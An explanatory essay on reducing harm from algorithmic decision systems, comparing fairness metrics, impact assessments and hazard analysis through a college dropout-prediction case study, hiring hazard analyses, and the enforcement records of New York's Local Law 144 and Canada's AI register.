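If a city council or college keeps a system, someone has to make it less harmful. Suppose an engineer learns that a model misses 56% of the people it should find in one group and 44% in another. The gap could come from the training data, the labels, the cut-off, or events in people's lives that engineers can't change. Fairness metrics, impact assessments and hazard analysis lead to different fixes, and someone other than an engineer often has to make them.

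### From a gap to a correction

One way to close a gap is to rebalance the training data. Suppose 250 of 500 students in group A and 400 of 500 in group B completed their course, or 65% overall. If completion did not depend on the group, each group would have 325 completers and 175 non-completers. An engineer can therefore count each completer in group A 325/250 = 1.3 times and each non-completer 0.7 times, and adjust group B in the same way. A model trained on the weighted records is less likely to associate membership of group A with failure. But it will overestimate group A's chances of completing if whatever held its members back is still there. When the training data simply has too few examples of a group, collecting more records is safer.

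Engineers can also change the labels. They can correct individual labels, such as performance ratings from a manager known to be unfair, or choose a new outcome to predict, as the maker of the hospital software did when it began predicting health as well as cost. Changing the labels can fix a fault that the other techniques leave in place, but someone has to know that the labels are wrong.

In constrained training, the engineer adds a penalty for the gap between groups to the usual prediction error, so the model is trained to minimise error + λ × gap. If λ is zero, training is unchanged. A larger λ puts more weight on narrowing the gap, even if the model makes more errors. The penalty covers only the gap in the formula, so other gaps can widen, as they did for the network trained to equalise selection rates on the Adult data.

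Engineers can set a different threshold for each group without changing the model. If a college flags students with at least a 50% risk of dropping out, it could lower the cut-off to 40% for a group whose struggling members it often misses. This needs only scores and group labels, so the buyer of a system can do it without the vendor's help. But two people with the same score can then be treated differently because they belong to different groups. Since 1991, US law has forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests by race or sex.

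A fairness metric gives engineers a target and a way to check the result, but it does not identify what causes a gap between groups. Checking the data can help, since a shortage of records and a questionable label need different fixes. Without such checks, engineers may just choose whichever technique closes the gap with the least effort.

### From an impact to a safeguard

People who assess the impact of the benefits model would mostly propose changes to how the department uses it. Besides having an officer speak to claimants before suspending payments, the department could tell claimants about the model, give them a quick appeal, use the model only for large overpayments, or cancel the project. Managers can make these changes without altering the software, which is useful when they cannot inspect it.

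Engineers get less help from impact assessments. In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) looked at a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. They found that its yes-or-no questions left no space for explanation, and that its questions about safeguards covered only whether a documented procedure existed. The designers did not have to record how they expected the system to behave, or which features of its training and design might cause harm. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert thought nobody could use such a document to recommend substantial improvements. Canada has since given officials more room to explain their answers, so some of this criticism may be out of date.

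Asking for technical detail does not guarantee that companies will provide anything useful. China requires companies to explain their recommendation algorithms in a government filing. Mehta and colleagues cite two Carnegie Endowment researchers who read part of the filing for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform. The researchers thought someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed what that part said.

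The opposite mistake is to describe one component in detail and overlook the system as a whole. A model card is a short document that reports how a model performs, often group by group. Mehta and colleagues argue that separate cards for the classifiers in BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot built from several models, would not explain how the chatbot behaves. They propose a running record in which designers state what they expect the system to do, how they will measure it and what they have changed since. An engineer could then connect a rise in complaints with a particular update. They concede that the existing version, Reward Reports, cannot yet track a system's performance over time.

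A department can cancel a project or set up an appeal without the missing detail about how the model weighs its inputs, but it needs that detail if it wants the model to make fewer mistakes.

### From a hazard to a requirement

*Beyond the ML Model* argues that hazard analysis differs from audits and impact assessments because analysts connect each harm they anticipate to a design decision. Its study of image generators describes a company where one team decides what to filter out of the training data and another builds the filters. The first team might send its instructions too late, leaving harmful images in the data. Analysts reverse this unsafe action to get a requirement that the filtering instructions arrive before anyone prepares the data.

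An engineer can see which harm the requirement is meant to prevent and can test whether the company meets it, but the requirement does not specify how to meet it. Managers could set a deadline for approving the filters, or the software could block training until someone has approved them.

The researchers applied both STPA and the older FMEA to three stages: preparing the data, combining the image generator with other models, and using it to make a film storyboard. At the first stage, FMEA identified 22 possible failures, 12 of them with clear social or ethical implications. For example, a filter meant to remove foreign languages might also remove new English words. Many such words come from marginalised groups, so the generator could fail to recognise words that artists from those groups use. FMEA focused on the filters themselves, while STPA also identified the late instructions.

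The six analyses found more than 50 possible failures and hazards. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, or less than two working weeks in all, which is a small amount of work if even a few of the problems are real. The team judged its findings mainly by comparing them with published research. It did not observe the new problems in a working product or test any fixes, so engineers would still have to work out which problems were worth their time.

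### Six corrections at an Ontario college

Many organisations buy the systems they use and so can't retrain them. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested what such a buyer can do about unfairness by adjusting a model's outputs.

The researchers studied a public college in Ontario that had bought software to predict which new students would not complete their programmes. Advisers contact the students it flags. The platform selected its algorithm automatically, and staff could add new kinds of data but could not adjust the model. Since the researchers could not experiment on the vendor's model either, they built a replica from 168,550 student records covering 2008 to 2023. They used about half of the records to train it and a quarter to set up the corrections, which left 42,138 for the final test.

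In the figures below, a "positive" is a flag, as in the COMPAS dispute, rather than a prediction of success, as in the paper. The replica produced these results before any fairness correction.

| Group | Students flagged | Completers wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | Non-completers missed (false negative rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 24.4% | 7.9% | 43.8% |
| International | 8.4% | 1.9% | 56.3% |
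| Men | 23.0% | 6.9% | 40.6% |
| Women | 12.2% | 3.4% | 56.1% |

The researchers then tried six published methods, adapted so that none needed access to the model. They ran each one separately for age, gender and residency.

| Correction | How it works | Predictions changed (age, gender, residency) | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Searches for a better single cut-off for everyone | 1,189; 942; 942 | Missed 49.9% of domestic non-completers, up from 43.8% |
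| Decoupled classifiers | Adjusts the scores separately for each group | 23; 0; 0 | Almost no effect |
| Reject option | Changes borderline predictions to favour a group treated as disadvantaged | 1,693; 1,688; 1,141 | Widened the gap in flag rates between domestic and international students from 16 to 21 points |
| Modification with bias scores | Reverses predictions that seem to depend on group membership | 0; 4,842; 76 | Nearly equalised wrongful flags for men and women, but missed far more non-completers |
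| Bias mitigation | Estimates how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and replaces some predictions | 86; 0; 706 | Widened the gap in flag rates by residency from 16 to 20 points |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets a cut-off for each group to flag about half of its members | 14,326; 14,329; 15,485 | Flagged 50% to 56% of each main group |

No method reduced the disparities consistently. The fourth correction came closest to meeting its goal, which was to give male and female completers the same chance of being wrongly flagged. It narrowed the gap between them from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3 by removing flags from students. As a result, the share of non-completers who were not flagged rose from 56.1% to 83.7% for women and from 40.6% to 73.4% for men. The published rates imply that about 3,400 of the 4,842 students who lost their flags did not complete.

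The metric on the college's dashboard improves while the errors that affect students and advisers stay the same or get worse, which McConvey and colleagues call "fairness theatre". A dashboard that also showed the false negative rate would have exposed the problem, so the case is a reason to report more than one metric.

The last correction had the opposite effect. It missed only 8.7% of international non-completers but wrongly flagged half of the international students who completed. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. However, the researchers chose the 50% target themselves. A target of 20% would have kept the list manageable, though it would still have moved errors between groups with different completion rates.

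### Corrections in the wrong direction

Two corrections, reject option and bias mitigation, widened the gap between domestic and international students. The researchers had programmed both corrections to treat the smallest group as disadvantaged. That group was international students, so the corrections gave them more predictions of success, even though the model already flagged them much less often than domestic students.

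Bias mitigation for residency changed 706 predictions, all for international students. The share of international non-completers that the model missed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%. Based on the published rates, about 580 of the 706 students did not complete.

McConvey and colleagues describe international students as already advantaged because the model predicted success for more of them. That is true if a flag mainly makes students feel singled out. If a flag mainly brings help, international students were already disadvantaged, because the model missed more of those who needed it. Either way, the two corrections widened the disparity.

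The researchers then reran both methods with a different rule, which favoured the group with the lowest rate of predicted success. Reject option now narrowed the gap in flag rates to about 9 points. Bias mitigation changed nothing, because the researchers had adapted it in a way that only worked on a minority.

Students whose gender the college recorded as unknown gained little from any method. The test data contained only 42 of them, including 18 completers, 6 of whom the model wrongly flagged. Two corrections wrongly flagged one fewer completer but missed three more non-completers. These numbers are too small to show much about how the methods would affect such students elsewhere.

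The study shows that after-the-fact corrections can easily go wrong, a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. The rule that the smallest group is disadvantaged came from the researchers' own code, not from the vendor, and they had considerably changed several of the published methods. They could not check whether the replica behaved like the real system. They also did not test what the college could have achieved with full access, for example by retraining the replica with a fairness constraint, so the results don't show how much better an engineer inside the vendor would have done.

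McConvey and colleagues recommend that colleges change what they buy as well as what they adjust. Contracts could require vendors to describe their training data and features, share regular audits with student representatives, and let the college have the model retrained when circumstances change. Students could sit on boards that decide which fairness criteria to use.

### One college, three sets of changes

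The following comparison is an illustration. Nobody has applied all three approaches to this college, and the proposals under impact assessment and hazard analysis are invented.

| | Fairness metrics | Impact assessment | Hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | The model misses 56% of international non-completers and 44% of domestic ones | Missed students get no help, and wrongly flagged students may feel they do not belong | A student can struggle for a whole term without an adviser noticing |
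| Proposed change | Retrain on different data or labels, or use separate cut-offs | Tell students about the score, let any student book an adviser, and forbid other uses of the score | Contact every student who shows signs of trouble within two weeks, whatever their score |
| Who must act | The vendor for retraining, the college for cut-offs | College managers | Advisers and teachers, and the vendor if the solution involves its software |
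| Still undecided | Which errors to equalise | How to build each safeguard | How to meet the requirement and pay for it |
| Check afterwards | Recalculate the error rates | Ask students and count their requests for help | Look for students who showed signs of trouble and heard from nobody |

Someone using metrics can describe the trade-offs of a change most precisely. In the rerun of reject option, which treated the two groups differently, the gap in missed non-completers fell from 12.5 points to 3.7, and the list became about 300 names shorter. But the published rates imply that the model missed about 230 more non-completers overall. The college could use these figures to debate whether the exchange was fair, which it could not do for a proposal to "improve human oversight".

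An impact assessor would be most likely to ask whether the college should use the software at all. McConvey and colleagues cite research that found limited evidence that acting on such predictions reduces dropout. The college might do more good by spending the licence fee on another adviser. Cancelling the contract would end the model's errors, but it would help struggling students only if something better replaced the software.

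A hazard analyst might define the loss as a student leaving without a qualification when they could have finished with help. The model scores students when they enrol, so its inputs include their school grades and part of their postcode but not whether they later stop attending. McConvey and colleagues imagine an international student who struggles quietly with coursework in a third language. The model predicts success, and the adviser doesn't learn of the problem until the student fails to register for the winter term.

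A more accurate enrolment score might still miss this student, but the requirement to respond to signs of trouble would cover the case. The college could meet that requirement through attendance alerts, referrals from teachers or a short conversation with every student. It could also get updated scores during the term, though vendors may charge extra for them.

The analyst could also treat the fairness corrections as control actions. One requirement might be that before anyone applies a correction, they use past records to estimate how many non-completers it would take off the list. An engineer could build this check in an afternoon, and it would have warned of both the 706 changes and the 4,842.

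The researchers had no information on which students had received help, a gap in the college's records that would affect whichever approach it chose. Without this information, the college cannot tell whether flagging students helps them, so it also cannot tell whether spreading flags more evenly would help.

### What practitioners think of hazard analysis

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* is based on interviews with 30 people at six companies in the summer of 2022. The interviewer introduced STPA and FMEA in about five minutes each, using a surgical technique and a car tyre as examples, and then discussed each for about ten minutes. None of the 30 was an expert in safety engineering, and only two worked as engineers. The interviews therefore record first impressions, mostly from researchers, advisers and managers.

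The interviewees liked the structure of both methods, but the fixes they preferred depended on their training. Engineers tended to suggest adjusting the model, building new datasets or blocking certain inputs and outputs. Ethicists, social scientists and designers preferred changes to the interface, company policy or user education. A method that starts from losses might help because people can use it without assuming which kind of fix is right.

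The interviewees also had doubts. Some did not know how to set the boundaries of an analysis when a model had many uses or no defined use. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might need to hire a new kind of person. Product teams earn credit for launches, but some of the recommended fixes could take months or years. Several interviewees wanted evidence that STPA worked before investing in it.

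### Hazards in two hiring processes

Broccia and colleagues went further by analysing real organisations with their own method, Fairness Hazard Analysis. They based it on Preliminary Hazard Analysis, a technique older than STPA, in which analysts list hazards early in a design and rate each one's severity and likelihood. In the fairness version, analysts draw the whole decision process, mark where unfair treatment could arise, and then rate the risk and propose a change for each hazard.

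The team studied recruitment at an international machinery manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and at a Swiss university school with about 150. Three human resources practitioners, one from the manufacturer and two from the school, described the processes and later commented on the results.

| | Manufacturer | University school |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found | 15 | 14 |
| Share of process elements affected | About 27% | About 17% |
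| Hazards that both analysts found independently | 7 | 6 |
| Hazards that concerned the use of AI | 1 | 3 |

The percentages do not show that the manufacturer was less fair, because an analyst could change them by splitting one activity into three, even if nobody hired differently. It is more informative that the two analysts independently agreed on fewer than half of the hazards. They kept the others after discussion, so working in pairs produced a longer list, but a different pair might well have produced a different list.

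Most of the hazards did not involve AI. A manager might write a job description around a favourite candidate, or reviewers might tire and judge later applications differently. An audit of the software alone would have missed these. One of the AI hazards was the school's use of a language model to write interview questions, which could favour candidates who had practised with the same model.

The practitioners considered most of the hazards realistic and most of the proposed changes feasible or useful, but rejected or corrected some. The manufacturer's representative called it "super realistic" that a CV's layout could influence a reviewer, yet refused to make applicants use a standard form because the company wanted a more personal approach. The analysts had reported that nobody was responsible for overseeing the school's process, but a practitioner there replied that she already oversaw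 professorial appointments, which could not go ahead without the required approvals. The school's practitioners also pointed out that large committees were hard to schedule and that detailed scoring rules had limits for qualitative judgements.

Broccia and colleagues conclude that analysts should separate the aim of a change from the way an organisation carries it out. For example, if an organisation does not require applicants to fill in a standard form, a recruiter could use a scoring guide, or software could extract the same facts from every CV. The researchers also want practitioners to help design the changes, because outsiders may propose something the organisation already does or cannot afford.

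A practitioner's approval of a change is not evidence that it would reduce harm. Someone who runs a hiring process can judge whether a change would fit the budget, but may not know whom the process treats unfairly. No job applicants took part in the study, and neither organisation implemented the proposals as part of it. Broccia and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether people could apply the method and whether those people found its results relevant, not whether hiring became fairer.

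An organisation with many departments could test the new rules by introducing them in a few departments at a time, in random order. Researchers could send the same invented applications to reviewers in each department and compare how much the ratings varied. They could also compare selection rates and ask rejected applicants how they had been treated. If the departments with the new rules did no better, the organisation would know that the rules had not worked, even though its list of hazards had been plausible.

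## What happens when the tools become legal duties

The machinery manufacturer that Broccia and colleagues studied was free to ignore all 15 of the hazards they found, but a law can take that freedom away. New York City has required employers to publish a fairness metric for some hiring software since 2023, and the Canadian government has required its departments to assess the impact of automated decisions since 2019. Both requirements have a poor record, though the tools are only part of the reason.

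### What New York's law requires

Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor to check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that software will help evaluate them. The fine is up to $1,500 per violation per day.

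The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that the calculation depends on the type of tool. If the software decides who moves forward, the auditor compares selection rates. If it produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

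Few employers interview half of their applicants, so results at the median can be misleading. Suppose a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, with these invented results.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 260 (52%) | 240 (48%) | 0.92 |
| Scored in the top 50 and got an interview | 35 (7%) | 15 (3%) | 0.43 |

The employer would publish the 0.92.

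The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a figure of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor also does not have to examine age or disability, so an audit under this law would have missed the absent over-55s in Barcelona.

### Who decides whether the law applies

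Under the city's rules defining "substantially assist or replace," the law applies if an employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

Suppose two employers buy the same software. The first gives the score 40% of the weight and the interview and past experience 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score and the interview 50% each and never lets the score overrule anything, so it does not need an audit, even though the score counts for more there. The federal test for high-impact AI, as Kupor reads it, leaves a similar gap for résumé screeners.

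Employers decide for themselves whether this definition covers them. About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent 155 student investigators to look for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

Wright and colleagues do not conclude that the 95% of employers without a posted audit broke the law. An employer might not use such software, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool is out of scope. It might also have done the audit and kept the results private, or posted them where nobody could find them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

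Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their results. At the top rate, a single violation that lasts all year costs $547,500, but a discrimination suit can cost much more. A published ratio of 0.7 might help a plaintiff bring one, and Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body has promised to protect employers who publish. This could be one reason nearly all the ratios they found were above 0.8, since employers with worse results may not have posted them.

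Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, from July 2023 until November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry estimate. These figures are not directly comparable, because a lot of tracking software does not score applicants, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many tools the law was meant to cover are never audited.

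### What the published audits contain

The posted reports are often hard to interpret. In 16% of them, the auditor used "test data" instead of records of real applicants. The law permits this if there are too few records. One auditor generated fake scores with a random number function, which will look fair whatever the tool does.

Three-quarters of the reports used real records, but the law lets auditors pool those records across employers and jobs. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to include results from the same analyses of the vendor HireVue's tools. A JetBlue applicant could not tell how many people in the figures had applied to JetBlue. Pooling can also hide discrimination, as Bommasani and colleagues found when they separated the pymetrics results by position.

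In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference this could make. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants did not state their race, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*).

Suppose a tool selected 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and 45% of the group with the highest selection rate. The published ratio would be 0.89. If another 20 applicants left the demographic question blank and all belonged to the first group, that group's rate could be anywhere from 40/120 (none of them selected) to 60/120 (all selected), and the ratio anywhere from 0.74 to 1.11. Across the published audits that gave the necessary figures, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

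That is a worst case, because it assumes everyone who left the question blank belongs to the same group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed these people had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. Employers must already publish how many people did not answer. They could narrow the range further, with almost no extra work, by also publishing the selection rate for those people.

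However, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This and the earlier study's finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8 can both be true, because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit reports 20, and each has an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one does is 56%. Some of the low ratios probably reflect small groups and chance. Others may be serious, but the law doesn't require anyone to investigate which ones are.

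Even a diligent reader would struggle to track a tool over time. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024, and some employers overwrote the earlier report by posting the new one at the same web address. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to publish.

### The state audits the city

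The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report.

According to DLA Piper, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list what these concerned: the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts audits under this law and would presumably gain from stricter enforcement.)

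The 17 are possible violations, which does not mean that 17 companies broke the law. But the comparison probably makes the city look better than it should, because all 32 companies came from outside researchers' lists of employers with published audits. The city was therefore checking employers that had made some effort, and it could not learn anything from the review about the many that had posted nothing.

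For those, the city relied on complaints. The state's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the agency received only two complaints about hiring tools in the whole period.

In June 2025, its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The agency did not treat this as a warning, and Mayuga said it would continue to put education first. She also said that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and that the previous administration had given it a new law to enforce without any new resources.

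In safety engineering terms, the agency is a controller with faulty feedback. It relies mainly on job applicants to report violations, but an applicant who never got a notice has no way of knowing there is anything to report. The agency would therefore receive few complaints whether employers were obeying the law or ignoring it.

Sources disagree about whether the agency could have done more. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, but the state's auditors concluded that it has this power and rarely uses it. If the auditors are right, much of the failure resulted from the agency's own choices, though it had very little money.

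The agency replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and ask the city's technology office for help. It declined to take the steps that would have best shown whether non-compliance was widespread: researching why so few people complain, setting up a process for finding violations without a complaint, and fully investigating the potential violations the state had already found.

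### New York since the audit

According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the agency has gained a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a new research division in 2026. The commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and algorithmic decision-making is one of his early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws.

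A bill introduced in May would add an AI oversight office to the agency, with an online portal for complaints. The office could recommend penalties but not impose them.

More staff should help with employers who know that the law applies to them and ignore it. It is harder to show that an employer wrongly exempted itself, because an investigator has to establish how much weight its recruiters really give a score, which takes interviews and internal documents. The agency has at least agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

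The city government has a similar problem with its own software. According to a separate state audit, described in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

### Canada's list of 409 systems

Canada's federal government also asks its departments to report their own AI. It published the first government-wide register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. The systems belong to 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. The rest may have no AI, or may not have reported it.

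Most of the systems in the register do office work. Das and colleagues classed 86% of the systems as internal, and many are chatbots, search tools or programs that summarise documents. Canada's impact assessment applies only to systems that make or support decisions about people, so most of these probably do not need one. The fields that Das and colleagues list do not include a system's impact level or whether a department has completed an assessment, so readers cannot use them to count missing assessments, a problem similar to null compliance in New York.

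"Internal" can also be misleading. Only officials operate the register's unemployment insurance model that closes "no change" cases, but a mistake can cost a claimant money. The register also includes a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system listed.

Nearly a quarter of the entries do not specify their data, and few explain how staff learn to interpret an output or spot mistakes. Some describe a system as a pilot or an experiment, but others mention no limitations, even for tasks such as classification, where errors are certain. An entry for software that checks identity documents stresses its speed and adds only that it works "when certain criteria are met".

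Das and colleagues conclude that the register presents AI as reliable equipment rather than as a source of decisions people might want to contest. This seems a fair reading of the entries, but it is an interpretation, and a register is only an inventory. A department may have described its training and error rates elsewhere, including in an impact assessment. Linking each entry to its assessment would address much of the criticism.

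### A published assessment that applicants could not use

Canada's immigration department published an impact assessment for one of its most consequential systems, which sorts visitor visa applications by risk and so affects how officers process them. It also published a review by the National Research Council. This case is close to how the rules are supposed to work, so it tests impact assessment better than a case in which officials ignored their duties.

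In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared these documents with Reddit discussions among visa applicants. The documents emphasise transparency, safeguards and limited effects. The applicants could not see how decisions were made, so they compared cases and tried to guess the criteria.

Delay was one of the harms that the documents did not adequately capture. A slow decision can cause someone to miss the first month of a course or a parent's funeral, but an official may see it as neutral because they think the applicant has not lost anything yet. The applicants' experience depended on which country they came from, although the documents describe one procedure for everyone.

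The study relies on visa applicants who post on Reddit. They are probably more anxious or frustrated than most applicants, and they can rarely tell whether software or an officer caused a delay. The study examines how applicants understood the process, not whether the software sorted similar applications differently. But it shows that a department can publish an assessment, have experts review it, and still leave the people affected with little they can use.

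Since 2018, the same department has also used Chinook, a tool that condenses visa files into a simplified view so that officers can decide faster. Lawyers have complained that refusals became generic and seemed unconnected to the evidence applicants sent. The department maintains that Chinook is an Excel-based tool that makes no decisions and is not AI. Even if that is accurate, a summary that leaves out an important document could lead to a wrongful refusal, just as a bad prediction could. Whether Canada's directive covers such a tool depends heavily on how the department describes it.

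### Newer laws

Other American states have started to regulate hiring software without copying New York's audit. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes two of them. Since January 2026, Illinois employers violate civil rights law if their use of AI has a discriminatory effect or if they don't tell employees they are using it. The state also bans the use of zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. In June it postponed the detailed rules on how to give notice.

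Connecticut's law takes effect in October 2027. Employers will have to tell applicants and employees which tool they use, what data it analyses and where the data come from. The law does not require them to commission a bias audit, but a court hearing a discrimination claim may consider whether the employer tested for bias.

Illinois's law avoids an odd feature of New York's, which lets an employer meet its duty by publishing a bad result. Enforcement in Illinois still depends on someone noticing the discrimination and bringing a case. Connecticut's law gives employers a reason to test, but also to run several tests and show the court the best result. Gerchick and colleagues cite researchers who call this "discrimination-hacking".

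The EU has no comparable record yet because it has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including Article 27's assessment of fundamental rights. When that duty takes effect, organisations will have to send their results to a national authority, so nobody will need to spend hundreds of hours searching company websites as Gerchick and colleagues did. But the authority will need enough staff and money to read the results, which New York's agency lacked.

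### Faults of the law and faults of the tool

New York and Canada chose different tools and ended up with similar problems.

| Problem | New York City's bias audit | Canada's impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | An employer escapes the duty if it says that a score does not outweigh other criteria | A department judges whether its own software supports a decision |
| Self-assessment | An outsider does the calculations, but on data that may come from other employers or from no real applicants | A department rates its own effects on people |
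| Publication | Reports are scattered across company websites, and new ones can replace old ones | Assessments are public, but the register's listed fields do not show which systems have one |
| Enforcement | The city waited for complaints, and the hotline lost most of the state's test calls | Below the highest impact level, the department approves its own system |

The random scores, the pooled data and the vanished reports are faults of the law rather than the tool, because New York could fix them by rewriting the law and keeping the same metric. It could require each employer to use its own applicants' records, report each type of job separately, and calculate the ratio at the cut-off its recruiters actually use. Gerchick and colleagues recommend other changes that need no new metric: a central public archive, a standard format that computers can read, and checks on more groups.

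Even the best possible law would leave some problems unsolved. Applicants can decline to state their race, so the data will always have gaps. Some groups will always be too small for a reliable impact ratio. And the ratio cannot show whether the people a tool rejected would have done the job well, or whether the tool predicts anything.

Canada could likewise have someone outside the department choose the ratings, require a reply to public comments, and link to each assessment in the register. Those changes would deal with the copied paragraphs in the unemployment insurance assessment, but they would do less for the visa applicants. Even honest immigration staff can easily overlook the harm of waiting, and they would have to ask applicants about it because a new approval procedure would not bring it to their attention.

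Neither record shows whether the duty made any decision fairer. In New York, the law has created work for at least 11 auditing organisations and made some figures public for the first time. Wright and colleagues argue that researchers still cannot tell whether discrimination has gone up or down, because they do not know which employers use the tools.

That part of the problem would be fairly easy to fix. The city could require every large employer to file a short statement each year that names its hiring software, gives the weight of each score, and either links to an audit or explains why the law does not apply. Employers could still lie, but the agency would have a list of claimed exemptions to check and a written record of any false reason.
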